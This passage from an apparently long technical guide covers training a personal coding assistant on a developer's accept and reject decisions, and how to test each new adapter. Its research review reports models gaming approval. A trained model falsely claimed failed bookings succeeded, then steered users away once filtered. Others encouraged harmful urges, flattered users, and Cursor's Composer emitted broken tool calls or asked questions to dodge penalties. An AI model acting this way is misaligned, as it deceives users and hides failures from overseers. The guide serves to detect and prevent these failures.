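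LINEUP had the best average on all 12 measures, though its lead over the next-best method on news accuracy was 0.004 with a standard deviation of 0.005. Most of its advantage came from the shared bank. With no personal training, LINEUP scored 0.634 on film tags and 0.549 on paper titles, both higher than the private adapters. It also did better when each user had only one past record. In that case, LINEUP improved on the shared model on both news measures, while private adapters scored no higher than the shared model on one of them.

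LINEUP's storage benefit disappears on a personal laptop. Sui and colleagues calculate that LINEUP takes up less space than private adapters once a service has 17 users. For 1,024 users, it needs 151 megabytes in total, nearly all of it for the shared parts, compared with 8.6 gigabytes for private adapters. A single user would need to store almost the full 151 megabytes instead of one 8-megabyte adapter. That still fits easily on a laptop, but the reasons to use LINEUP locally would be its accuracy and its short personal training.

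The developer can't build the bank alone, because that requires other people's histories on the same kind of task. Sui and colleagues trained a separate bank for each task and didn't test coding. Their results suggest that if a company already has such data, most of its users probably don't need a private LoRA. The results don't show whether a person needs one when their assistant comes with no shared bank.

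### Choosing a method

| Method | Conditions that favour it | Reading and correcting it |
|---|---|---|
| Written profile | The user can state the preference, or has just started | The user edits a line, and the next request follows the new text |
| Retrieved examples | Habits differ between kinds of task or change often | The assistant can list the past decisions it used, and the user can delete one |
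| Generated adapter | The user has a handful of examples and fairly common tastes, and the vendor supplies a hypernetwork | Nobody can read the weights, but changing the examples produces a new adapter quickly |
| Shared bank with a small personal code | The vendor has trained a bank on the same task | Nobody can read the eight numbers, but refitting them is a small job |
| Private adapter | The log has several hundred trusted decisions, and the habit is stable and hard to describe | Nobody can read the weights; the user must change the log and retrain, or switch the whole adapter off |

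Being able to correct the model's behaviour matters most when a preference changes. If the developer starts a refactoring and wants sweeping edits for a month, they can change one line in a profile. A private adapter would keep favouring short edits until enough new decisions outweighed the old ones, and switching it off would also remove everything else it had learned.

The developer should therefore start with a profile, add retrieval if it helps, and train an adapter only when the log has several hundred trusted decisions and the assistant still makes the same mistakes. The developer should then compare the adapter with the base model that has the profile and retrieved examples in its prompt. If the adapter beats only the bare base model, hours of training may have taught it only what one sentence in the profile already covers.

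## How training on approval changes the assistant's behaviour

None of the objectives for accept and reject data includes a term for whether an edit works or helps the developer. Training on acceptance usually favours useful edits because developers usually accept them. But developers also accept edits that only look right, and they can't reject an edit that the assistant never proposes. Training therefore strengthens any behaviour that correlates with acceptance, whether or not it is useful.

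Nearly all the evidence on how training on a user's own approval changes an assistant's behaviour comes from simulated users, companies that trained one model for everybody, or models given information about a user in the prompt.

### Three ways to a higher acceptance rate

Suppose a fault in the password form causes the login crash, but the developer is sure the cause is a database query. Months of training on accept and reject decisions could change the assistant's response in several ways.

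| What the adapter learns | What the assistant does | Result for the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Real taste | Fixes the form with a short edit to one function | Less time spent correcting proposals |
| Agreeing too readily | Rewrites the database query, as the developer expected | The bug remains, under new code |
| Avoiding rejection | Asks another question, or does only the easy part of the request | The hard part comes back to the developer |

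The acceptance rate rises in every row, so the rate alone can't show which change has happened.

Avoidance can develop even if the log contains no approvals of it. When training makes a rejected edit less likely, some other output must become more likely, because the probabilities of all possible outputs add up to 1. That could be a better edit, but it could also be a question or a trivial change.

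There is good evidence that training can teach an assistant a user's preferences. Wang and colleagues had a language model play three users of a 4-billion-parameter assistant: a student who wanted homework answers that didn't look AI-written, a teaching assistant who wanted detailed grading, and a teacher who wanted warm comments. They counted the sessions until the assistant's first reply matched the user's preference three times in a row. With a separate model for each user, this took 15.0 sessions on average. It took 21.1 when training used only a verdict on each reply, the nearest equivalent to accept and reject decisions. Two systems that stored notes without changing the weights each took 15.1.

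But the measure checked only whether the output matched the user's taste. Grading counted as detailed if it reached 100 tokens, and comments counted as warm if they contained phrases such as "well done!" An assistant that padded its grading or praised wrong answers would also have passed.

### How a small bias in approvals grows

Companies usually train models on people's preferences through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) works out when such training makes a model agree more often with a user's mistake. The analysis starts from the same ideal model as the derivation of DPO. That model multiplies each output's reference probability by exp(R/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1.

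Let p be the share of the reference model's answers that go along with the mistake. Let M be the average of exp(R/β) over those answers, and C the average over answers that correct the mistake. Training then changes the share by

p(1 − p)(M − C) / Z, where Z = pM + (1 − p)C

Agreement rises if M is larger than C and falls if M is smaller. Suppose the base model accepts the developer's wrong diagnosis 30 percent of the time, and the developer's approvals give M = 1.5 and C = 1. Then Z is 1.15, and the acceptance rate rises by 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.5 / 1.15, or about 9 percentage points, to 39 percent.

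The factor p(1 − p) is largest when the base model is split evenly between the two kinds of answer. With the same approvals, a model that went along with the mistake 1 percent of the time before training would do so 1.5 percent of the time afterwards. A small model on a laptop is probably split on more questions than a large one, so approvals can change its behaviour more.

Shapira and colleagues prove that if agreeing answers earn a higher average reward, even very weak optimization raises their share, so light training doesn't remove the problem. The effect of strong optimization is harder to predict, because a few answers with extremely high rewards can dominate M or C and reverse it. In their experiments, rewards that favoured agreement were common and shifted behaviour in every configuration.

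Like other drift, this effect compounds if each new adapter becomes the reference model for the next run. With the same approvals each time, five runs would raise the share from 30 percent to about 76 percent. If the base model remained the reference for every run, the ideal share would stay at 39 percent.

Shapira and colleagues also derive a remedy, applying the smallest penalty for agreement that keeps it from rising above the base model's level. But their definition of sycophancy covers only agreement with false beliefs, and a decision log doesn't record which of the developer's beliefs are false.

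### Training on simulated thumbs up and thumbs down

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes the early experiment closest to the developer's loop. The experiment started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an 8-billion-weight model with safety training, and applied KTO in rounds. In each round, the current model talked with simulated users, and a second language model rated its replies from 1 to 10 as those users would. The best-rated sixteenth of conversations counted as thumbs up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs down. One pass of KTO over these labels produced the model for the next round, and the rounds continued until ratings stopped rising.

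They built four kinds of conversation, with about 128,000 different openings:

| Environment | The simulated user | What earned a high rating | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Describes a harmful urge, such as gambling or theft | Support for the urge | Encouraging it, sometimes with practical advice |
| Booking assistance | Wants a flight, hotel, restaurant or event, but the booking tool always fails | A reply with no bad news | Claiming success, or steering the user away from booking |
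| Action advice | Is unsure whether to try something harmful | The good experience that follows if the user tries it | Leaving out the risks |
| Political questions | Asks a question that reveals a political view | Agreement with the view | Agreeing strongly, even with extreme views |

Before training, the model behaved acceptably except that it gave some poor action advice and tended to agree with users about politics. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and became more extreme. In one therapy conversation, a simulated pharmacist with a gambling problem considered selling medication from the pharmacy. The trained model called the plan clever and explained how to keep colleagues from noticing.

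The booking result is the most relevant to a coding assistant, because a failed booking resembles a failed test. If the assistant reports that a fix works when its tests have failed, a developer who sees only the report may accept the fix. The log would then record the false report as a good example.

Williams and colleagues saw similar behaviour when they used supervised training on only the best-rated conversations, though it developed more slowly and less reliably. The choice of KTO therefore doesn't explain these results. Three Gemma-2 models, the largest with 27 billion weights, also became more harmful. Some of the behaviour spread to other tasks. For example, a model trained only on action advice consistently lied about bookings.

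#### When only a few users reward harm

Most people in therapy probably don't want encouragement to gamble, so Williams and colleagues reduced the share of simulated therapy users who rewarded it to 2 percent. The model learned to encourage those users to gamble and gave the rest appropriate advice. It identified them from notes in the prompt about their character, such as a tendency to depend heavily on the chatbot.

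In a test where half the users rewarded harmful advice, the notes distinguished them only by favourite colour, red for those users and blue for the others. The model learned this cue even faster than more revealing ones. When the opening messages were identical and the model had to work out the user's type from the conversation, it gave harmful advice in 75 percent of conversations with users who rewarded it and 20 percent with users who didn't.

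#### Safeguards that moved the problem

Mixing general safety examples into the training data helped only a little, even when they made up 75 percent of the data. But they improved the model's scores on public tests for sycophancy and toxicity, so a harmful model could look safer.

Filtering worked better but not reliably. A separate model, GPT-4o-mini, removed harmful conversations before each round of training, which often reduced the harm. In the booking environment, however, the trained model switched from one kind of deception to another. It stopped claiming that bookings had succeeded and began to talk users out of booking. The filter had access to the failed tool calls, and its instructions listed hiding an error as an example of deception, but it still let through many conversations with subtle steering, and KTO then trained the model on them.

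Williams and colleagues also prompted some trained models to write out their reasoning before replying. The reasoning nearly always presented the harmful advice as good for the user, even though training had included no written reasoning. A local assistant's explanation of why it proposed an edit is therefore weak evidence about the effect of training.

#### How far to trust the simulation

The experiment shows what KTO does when approvals reward harm, but not how often this happens with real approvals. Williams and colleagues told the rating model outright that some users wanted support for a harmful decision, or that the booking customer disliked errors. They also told the booking assistant that users wouldn't know about an error unless it mentioned one. They acknowledge that it is unrealistic for a tool to always fail or for a harmful choice to lead to higher ratings.

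The paper cites a concurrent study with real people, in which training on human ratings led models to mislead the raters about factual and coding answers. That study supports the basic mechanism in a setting closer to the developer's, though the harm was less dramatic.

### Do real people reward misplaced agreement?

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) looked for this reward in three large sets of human judgements. An automatic grader scored how far each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim deserved agreement. The grader matched the majority of three human labellers on 92 percent of 299 test items.

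| Dataset | Preferred answer agreed more | Equal | Preferred answer agreed less | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (paid crowdworkers) | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 points |
| Chatbot Arena (public website users) | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 points |
| Community Alignment (annotators in five countries) | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 points |

People favoured agreement with the user only slightly, and often most strongly when the user was right. This weakens the common explanation that human feedback teaches flattery because people generally prefer it. The approvals in Williams and colleagues' simulation also look unusual in light of this, at least as an average across users.

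The average is more reassuring than the result for wrong claims about morals or relationships, where the gap was +23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, +3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment. Chatbot Arena is the closest of the three to a decision log, because its voters choose between answers to their own questions. But few of the developer's requests concern morals or relationships. The dataset also combines many people's preferences, so the gap for one person could be much larger or smaller.

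Bhattacharjee and colleagues also tested whether a mild bias in the reward changes a model's weights. They trained copies of Llama 3.2 3B with rewards from an automatic judge, which scored answers for qualities such as supportiveness and social harmony in one group and for the opposite qualities in the other. After 1,000 steps, the first group agreed inappropriately in 39.9 percent of tests and the second in 36.9 percent.

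The difference was small but grew steadily, from 0.3 points at step 10 to 3 points at step 1,000. It probably overstates the typical effect, because the researchers chose 20 qualities because they were likely to reward agreement. With 20 randomly chosen qualities, some differences were in the opposite direction.

### What happened in deployed systems

The April 2025 update to GPT-4o is the best-known case of approval training going wrong. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on April 25 and began withdrawing it three days later.

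The company's early assessment was that the update's changes had together weakened the main reward, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Besides the thumbs reward, the changes involved memory and fresher data, and each had looked beneficial by itself. The case therefore can't show how much of the damage came from the thumbs reward.

The OpenAI update shows why approval is a poor test of a model trained on approval. Before release, OpenAI tried the update on a small number of users and looked at measures that included thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The users seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and released it because of the positive user results. A developer who judged a new adapter only by its acceptance rate would make the same mistake.

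#### Hearts and goodbyes at Meta

Meta's results are easier to interpret because its models differed only in how much weight training gave to user approval. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a model to predict which replies from the Meta AI chatbot would receive a heart reaction, then used its predictions as a reward alongside scores for helpfulness and safety. They compared chatbots trained with different weights on that reward in live use, with at least a million prompts for each.

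| Weight on hearts | Change in heart reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Users often send a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so replies containing "bye" had received hearts about twice as often as the average reply. As a result, the chatbot trained with the larger weight on hearts sometimes said goodbye turn after turn to a user who hadn't finished. Both heart-trained chatbots asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original.

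About 0.1 percent of messages received a heart, so the 28 percent increase amounts to only 28 more hearts per 100,000 messages. Han and colleagues favoured the smaller weight as a compromise. They also found that their heart predictor sometimes penalized justified refusals, and they relied on the separate safety reward to counteract this. A local adapter trained only on accept and reject decisions has no separate safety reward.

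#### Broken tool calls and extra questions at Cursor

Cursor trains its coding agent, Composer, on how people respond to its work. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes two ways the agent learned to avoid bad scores.

Cursor's Composer model uses tool calls to read files and run commands. Its training program originally discarded any example with an invalid call. On a task Composer was likely to fail, an invalid call therefore received no reward, while a real attempt would probably receive a negative reward. If a good result scores +1 and a bad one −1, an attempt with a 30 percent chance of success scores 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 on average, which is worse than being discarded. Composer began to produce invalid calls on such tasks. Cursor fixed this by counting them as bad examples.

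The other problem was harder to spot because it resembled good behaviour. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, so asking a clarifying question carried no risk of a penalty for bad code. Composer started asking questions instead of making risky edits. Some of those questions were probably useful, but the reward included no incentive to stop asking and start editing. Without a change, the share of responses with edits would have fallen steeply. Cursor noticed the decline in its monitoring and changed the reward to stabilize the rate of edits, though it hasn't published the new formula.

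Cursor also reports gains from this kind of training. In live comparisons for Composer 1.5, edits remained in the codebase 2.28 percent more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 percent, and response delay fell by 10.3 percent. The first two figures could also improve if an agent attempted fewer risky edits, so the editing rate matters when interpreting them.

Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make cheating harder to sustain. An agent that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, but people with work to finish will complain, and each failed trick becomes a bug report. This is a fair point about tricks that annoy people, but it doesn't cover tricks they like, as the GPT-4o case shows. The argument also depends on the reward capturing what users want. Cursor discovered the problem with the extra questions through its own monitoring, which relied on a view of the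 whole service that no single user has.

### When the personal information is in the prompt

Two studies from 2026 measured whether a model becomes more sycophantic when it is given more information about a user. Both put the information in the prompt, which is closer to using stored notes than to training an adapter.

Kelley and Riedl (2026), in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, tested nine models on five datasets. They generated descriptions of 500 fictional people with varied ages, jobs and personalities, and added a random description to each personalized prompt. For most tasks, another model then compared the personalized reply with the reply to the same prompt without the description. The table shows how often that model rated the personalized reply higher on each quality, so 50 percent means no difference.

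| Task | Emotional validation | Hedging | Going along with the user's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal advice | 65.8% | 70.0% | 26.8% |
| Judging a user who was at fault | 63.8% | 68.3% | 50.9% |
| Debate | – | – | 70.4% |

Personalization made the models gentler in both tasks where the study measured tone. Its effect on their independence varied by task. When giving advice, eight of the nine models became less likely to accept the user's framing of the problem. In moral judgements there was no consistent change, and on factual questions personalization didn't systematically increase sycophancy. In debates, the models became more open to the user's position. Adding neutral, impersonal text had no such effect in the one model tested, so longer prompts don't explain the result.

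Challenging a user's framing isn't always an improvement. A model that knows a user is anxious may treat a real problem at work as a symptom of anxiety, and that response would count as independence. Still, in the advice results, more personal information did not always produce more agreement.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues found a more consistent increase. They wrote 3,298 messages from particular fictional users, each designed to invite undue agreement, and sent them to 14 models with and without a one-paragraph profile. A profile that matched the user raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by 7.0 points on average. Every model's rate rose, by between 0.3 points (Claude 4.6 Opus) and 21.4 points (GPT-4o Mini). Another person's profile made little difference, and a long conversation about science and mathematics lowered the rate by 1.5 points. When a long conversation came between the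 matching profile and the message, the two together raised the rate by 2.4 or 3.5 points, depending on the conversation.

The studies may disagree partly because they matched people to questions differently. Kelley and Riedl attached descriptions at random, while Bhattacharjee and colleagues tailored each message to the person in the profile and chose messages likely to cause trouble. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) also links memory profiles to more agreement, with exceptions. Profiles didn't increase agreement in Llama 4 Scout, possibly because that model wrote poor profiles. Other ways of personalizing a model could have different effects, according to the study.

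Training on decisions is one of those other ways. A profile gives the model information about the developer but doesn't reward it for pleasing them, whereas training an adapter does so directly. This training makes the assistant more independent if the developer tends to accept edits that correct a wrong diagnosis, in which case C is larger than M in the formula above, and less independent if the developer tends to reject them.

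### One user instead of many

A personal adapter learns from far less data than a company's model. Cursor uses billions of tokens in each five-hour cycle, while the developer makes about 40 decisions a day. With a low rank, a low learning rate and the base model as a fixed reference, a few hundred decisions probably can't train an elaborate strategy for handling the developer.

But the model may need very few examples to learn a simple trick. In each round, Williams and colleagues sampled 160 openings per environment and kept a sixteenth as good examples and a sixteenth as bad. For booking, that is 10 of each, or 40 of each if the setting counts the four types of booking separately. Even the larger figure is only two days of the developer's decisions. Their training had advantages that a personal log lacks. It picked the extremes from a larger set, repeated the same situation many times,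 and used four times the learning rate recommended for KTO. A small log protects least when the same situation keeps recurring, such as a test that fails every day.

According to *LLM Hypnosis* (2025), users who can only rate a model's outputs can make it spread false information with a small amount of malicious feedback. The developer has no reason to sabotage their own assistant, but consistent mistakes in their accept and reject decisions could have a similar effect.

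The lack of other users is a more serious difference. Suppose one developer in 50 accepts 90 percent of edits that hide an error message instead of fixing its cause, because the program seems to work afterwards. The others accept 20 percent of those edits, and everyone accepts 60 percent of real fixes.

| Training data | Accepted edits that hide the error | Accepted real fixes | Training favours |
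|---|---|---|---|
| All 50 developers | 21.4% | 60% | Real fixes |
| The one developer alone | 90% | 60% | Hiding the error |

In central training, feedback from the other 49 developers outweighs this one's. That protection is incomplete, since Williams and colleagues' model learned to treat 2 percent of its users differently, but the model first had to distinguish those users from the rest. A personal adapter doesn't need to, because every request comes from the same person. A habit that exploits that person's blind spot therefore earns approval every time. In a footnote, Williams and colleagues predict that adapters for individual users would make the effects they found worse, but they didn't test this.

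Programming provides some correction that therapy conversations lack. Hidden errors tend to resurface, colleagues review code, and automatic tests give the same result whatever the developer believes. This helps only if the evidence reaches the log before training, and many hidden errors will surface only after the next commit, when the edit is already logged as good.

No published study appears to have followed one real person's adapter for weeks or months and checked whether it became more agreeable or more evasive. Wang and colleagues come closest, but their users were simulated, and the experiment ended once the assistant had learned the preference. Whether weaker training or missing outside opinions matters more is therefore a matter of judgement. Weaker training probably matters more for a log made up mainly of decisions about code style, while missing opinions probably matter more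 for one full of diagnoses, advice or reports on whether something worked.

The developer's program can act on that difference by training on decisions about the form of an edit and leaving out those that depend on whether a claim is true. It also needs to check separately whether the assistant is avoiding edits, because a log of accepted and rejected edits doesn't include the assistant's questions or broken actions. The program should record these too, count broken actions as failures, and compare how often the assistant attempts an edit with the adapter on and off. If the acceptance rate rises while attempts fall, the adapter may have learned mainly which requests to avoid.

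## Testing an adapter before it replaces the old one

A new adapter can raise the acceptance rate and still be worse than the old one, because the assistant may have learned to avoid hard edits or to agree with a wrong diagnosis. Training can also change its answers to requests that never appear in the decision log, and the developer may not notice for months. The update test has to catch this damage before the new adapter replaces the old one. The evidence on what can go wrong comes from one small text classifier and from language models trained on public datasets, not from one person's accept and reject decisions.

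### Requests that match nothing the assistant knows

Many voice assistants sort each request into one of a fixed set of commands and should reject a request that fits none of them. In *Does Personalization Break Trust?*, Prajapati and Pushp (2026) tested whether personal training makes a model worse at rejecting such requests. They trained DistilBERT, a text model with 66 million weights, on five public collections of requests. They then taught it new commands with a rank-8 LoRA adapter and five examples per command, as a phone might learn its owner's shortcuts.

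The usual way to spot an out-of-scope request is to check whether the model's highest probability for any command is low. Prajapati and Pushp used AUROC to measure how well this works. AUROC is the chance that a random out-of-scope request looks less familiar than a random in-scope one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

| Benchmark | Before training | After training | Drop | Drop with distance scoring | After training, with distance scoring |
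|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLINC150 | 0.964 | 0.886 | 0.078 | 0.004 | 0.970 |
| Banking77 | 0.873 | 0.806 | 0.067 | 0.027 | 0.878 |
| HWU64 | 0.866 | 0.769 | 0.097 | 0.023 | 0.868 |
| SNIPS | 0.945 | 0.687 | 0.258 | 0.091 | 0.874 |
| MASSIVE | 0.842 | 0.787 | 0.055 | 0.027 | 0.847 |

The model got worse at rejecting requests it should not accept on all five benchmarks. Its accuracy on the older commands also fell by 8 to 31 points, while accuracy on the newly taught commands held up. A test of only the new commands would have missed both problems. On CLINC150, 68 percent of the wrongly accepted requests were classified as new commands, compared with the roughly 3 percent expected if the errors had been spread evenly.

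Much of the drop came from the scoring method. Distance scoring measures how far a request's internal representation lies from the nearest known command (its Mahalanobis distance), without using the model's probabilities. When Prajapati and Pushp used this score both before and after training, the drop shrank by 51 to 95 percent. Training had mostly made the probabilities overconfident and had changed the underlying representations less. An assistant that relies on the probabilities would still show the full drop.

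Switching to distance scoring after training recovered most of the loss on CLINC150, SNIPS and MASSIVE, and added about 2 milliseconds per request. Scores also rose on the other two benchmarks, but the margins of error overlapped. Choosing a new rejection threshold didn't help, because it doesn't change how the requests are ranked. Keeping the adapter's changes away from the strongest directions in the base weights didn't reliably help either.

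A coding assistant writes text instead of choosing from a list, so neither the size of the drop nor the fix applies to it directly. The equivalent mistake would be to propose an edit when the developer names a file that doesn't exist or asks for a deployment the assistant has no tool to perform. A log full of accepted edits contains few examples where the right response was to point out the missing file or tool.

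### Weaker refusals after harmless training

Before release, chat models learn to refuse harmful requests, but later training on harmless data can partly undo this. Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026) present SafeTune, a software library for measuring and repairing such damage, in *A Unified Faithful Library for Auditing and Repairing Safety Drift*. They trained four models with LoRA for one pass over ordinary data and averaged the refusal rates on seven sets of harmful requests. The last five columns show the change in percentage points.

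| Base model | Refusals before | Maths | Code | General instructions | Medical | Legal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80.3% | −2.8 | −29.2 | −39.9 | −23.8 | −28.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 78.1% | −5.6 | −64.5 | −44.2 | −15.7 | −35.9 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 70.1% | 0.0 | −22.9 | −26.4 | – | – |
| Qwen3-4B | 65.5% | −4.6 | −0.3 | −31.1 | – | – |

Training on code barely affected Qwen3-4B but cut the share of harmful requests that Llama-3.2-3B refused from 78 percent to 14 percent. Each figure comes from a single run, so small differences mean little. But the large ones show that the developer can't predict the damage from the subject of the training data and has to measure it for each adapter.

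In *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on 5,000 harmless instructions and tracked how far its weights moved toward those of a copy trained on harmful answers. The weights moved quickly at first, but the model's safety score fell only from about 5 to 4. The movement then slowed, yet the score fell below 1. If each weekly update continues training the previous adapter, several updates could pass a safety check comfortably before one fails badly.

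The choice of examples matters as well as their number. The same paper ranked harmless examples by how far each would push the weights in the harmful direction, then trained separate models on sets of 1,000. The attack success rate, which is the share of harmful requests that drew an unsafe answer, ranged from 2.55 percent for the lowest-ranked set to 71.27 percent for the highest. An adapter trained on a log of 800 edits could fall anywhere in that range.

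Training on harmless data doesn't always make a model less safe, and safety measurements can be misleading. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) trained four models for five passes on each of five datasets. Safety often fell during the first two passes and then recovered. Training Qwen3-4B on maths cut its rate of harmful answers from 27.0 to 8.5 percent.

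After training on multiple-choice questions, some models answered safety questions with a single letter, and the automatic judge marked many of these meaningless answers as unsafe. Results also depended on the test questions, as Llama-3.1-8B trained on maths looked safer than the original on one benchmark and less safe on another. Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend always measuring whether the answers are coherent. The developer should also use at least two sets of harmful requests and read some of the answers.

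General safety tests can miss damage in the area where the assistant works. Seth and colleagues trained a credit-risk assistant on 1,035 loan decisions, and its refusal rate on general harmful requests fell only from 91.5 to 87.5 percent. On prompts designed to elicit illegal lending discrimination, refusals fell from 8.3 percent to zero. The share of answers that used traits such as sex or religion as a justification rose from 66.7 to 95.8 percent. The original model was already poor at this, but it would have been hard to tell from the general test that training had made it worse. An adapter for a developer who works on payroll code therefore needs to be tested on prompts about payroll.

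### The effect of the objective and the amount of training

A higher learning rate usually weakens a model's safety more. In *DataRx*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained three models on seven tasks at learning rates of 2 × 10⁻⁵ and 2 × 10⁻⁴. The higher rate did much more damage to safety on most tasks, but it also generally gave better task accuracy. A developer who chose settings by accuracy alone would therefore tend to pick the less safe rate.

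*Objective Matters* (Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) compared six training objectives on the same data. After 25,000 to 50,000 tokens of training, the models were about equally easy to trick into harmful answers. From 200,000 tokens upward they differed more, and those trained with supervised training or DPO became vulnerable fastest. ORPO, which adds a preference term to the supervised loss, did best at the largest amounts, with an attack success rate of 8.7 percent after 800,000 tokens of maths.

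Three passes through 800 decisions of 1,000 tokens each come to 2.4 million tokens, well past the point where the choice of objective started to matter. But the comparison doesn't show which objective would be safe for the developer's log. Vennemeyer and colleagues didn't test KTO, and their rejected examples for DPO and ORPO included unsafe answers, which an ordinary log of code edits wouldn't contain. Most differences between objectives were also within the margins of error when averaged over all amounts of training and five kinds of attack.

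They also looked for persona drift, a change in the character a model shows when answering personality questions. Supervised training and DPO made models more likely to choose manipulative, narcissistic or callous answers, mostly after at least 400,000 tokens. ORPO and a penalty for moving away from the reference model produced no measurable drift. Scores for truthfulness, toxicity and gender bias stayed mostly stable, so those tests wouldn't have revealed the change.

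### The update test, step by step

1. **Hold out the latest decisions.** The program sets aside the newest 200 trusted decisions, about a week's work, and trains on earlier ones. A random split would put edits from the same refactoring on both sides, and the adapter could score well by remembering the refactoring. A split by time also matches the adapter's real job, which is to handle next week's requests.

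2. **Compare the old and new adapters on those decisions.** For each logged edit, the program calculates the log-ratio under both adapters, using the base model as the reference. A good adapter gives accepted edits higher log-ratios than rejected ones. The old adapter must not have trained on the held-out decisions either, or it has an unfair advantage.

3. **Run a fixed set of prompts.** The program gives the same prompts to the base model, the old adapter and the new one. The developer reviews every prompt where the new adapter fails and either of the others passes.

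4. **Try the new adapter blind on live work.** For each new task, the program picks one of the two adapters at random and doesn't show which. It keeps the same adapter until the task ends, because a follow-up request depends on the earlier answers.

5. **Keep the old adapter.** If the new one passes, it goes into use, and the old one stays on the disk for a quick return.

The fixed set needs prompts of several kinds:

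| Prompts | Example | A pass requires |
|---|---|---|
| General tasks | Coding problems with automatic tests, including languages absent from the log | Code that passes the tests |
| Refusals | Harmful requests, mixed with harmless ones that sound similar | Refusing the first kind and answering the second |
| Out-of-scope requests | "Fix the bug in billing.py", when no such file exists | Saying that the file is missing |
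| Disagreement | The developer blames the database, but the error comes from the password form | Correcting the diagnosis |
| Willingness to try | Hard but possible edits | Attempting the edit about as often as the base model |

The disagreement prompts test for sycophancy, which the acceptance rate can hide. They should include cases where the user is right, since an assistant that contradicts everyone would otherwise pass.

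Comparing each new adapter with the base model catches slow decline. Ten updates that each lost 2 points could all pass a comparison with the previous adapter and leave the assistant 20 points worse.

None of these prompts should enter the training data. The developer should occasionally replace some of them, because repeatedly choosing settings that pass the same prompts fits the adapter to those prompts.

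### What one user's decisions can show

Suppose the developer accepted 60 percent of 200 held-out decisions. The 95 percent margin of error on that rate is

1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 / 200) = 0.068

or about 7 points either way. The true rate could easily be 54 or 66 percent. Comparing two adapters is harder, because both rates are uncertain. With 200 decisions for each, the margin on the difference is nearly 10 points.

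To plan a live trial, the developer needs the number of decisions per adapter that gives a good chance of detecting a real improvement. For a rise from p₁ to p₂, the usual formula is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The value 1.96 limits false alarms to 5 percent, and 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting the rise. At 40 decisions a day split between two adapters, the trial would take this long:

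| True change in acceptance | Decisions per adapter | Working days |
|---|---|---|
| 60% to 62% | About 9,330 | 467 |
| 60% to 65% | About 1,470 | 73 |
| 60% to 70% | About 350 | 18 |
| 60% to 75% | About 150 | 7 or 8 |
| 60% to 80% | About 80 | 4 |

A 5-point rise would be worthwhile, but confirming it would take about three and a half months. With a new adapter every four working days, the program would have produced about 18 more by then. A four-day trial can detect only changes of about 20 points or more, so its main use is to catch an adapter that performs much worse than the old one.

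The required sample sizes are larger in practice because decisions within one task tend to go the same way. If each task has five decisions with a correlation of 0.2, the required sample size rises by a factor of 1 + 4 × 0.2 = 1.8, from 1,470 to about 2,650. The developer should fix the length of the trial in advance, because checking the result every evening and stopping when it looks good raises the false alarm rate far above 5 percent.

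A paired comparison can detect smaller differences with the same amount of data. In step 2, both adapters can predict the same 200 decisions by treating a high log-ratio as an accept. Only the decisions on which they disagree count in the comparison. If they disagree on 30, the new adapter must be right on at least 21 for its advantage to be significant at the 5 percent level.

The developer can also compare edits side by side. For each of 50 recent requests, the program generates an edit with each adapter and shows the two in random order without labels. If the developer prefers the new adapter's edit in 33 or more cases, the result is statistically significant. If the developer's true preference for the new adapter is 70 to 30, the test has about an 80 percent chance of detecting it. The comparison takes perhaps an hour. It measures what the developer likes, so it can't replace the tests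 of correctness and disagreement.

One long trial makes sense if it tests the training method instead of a single adapter. The program could send half the tasks to whichever adapter is current and the other half to the base model with a written profile. After a few months, the developer would know whether training adapters had been worth the effort.

The developer needs the fixed set to catch rare failures. If an adapter does something dangerous in one proposal out of 200, the developer has a 37 percent chance of seeing no case in a week of 200 proposals. A fixed set can contain hundreds of prompts chosen to provoke the failure. If the adapter passes all of 300 such prompts, its true failure rate on prompts of that kind is probably below 1 percent (the upper 95 percent limit is roughly 3/n, where n is the number of prompts). This part of the test also takes the least human effort, since no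 person has to make 300 decisions.

### Why the old log can't fully score a new adapter

Every verdict in the log is on an edit that an earlier model proposed. Given the same request, the new adapter will usually write a different edit, which has no verdict in the log. Suppose the developer accepted a short fix for the login crash. The new adapter might give that fix a high log-ratio and still propose a different short fix that fails on empty usernames.

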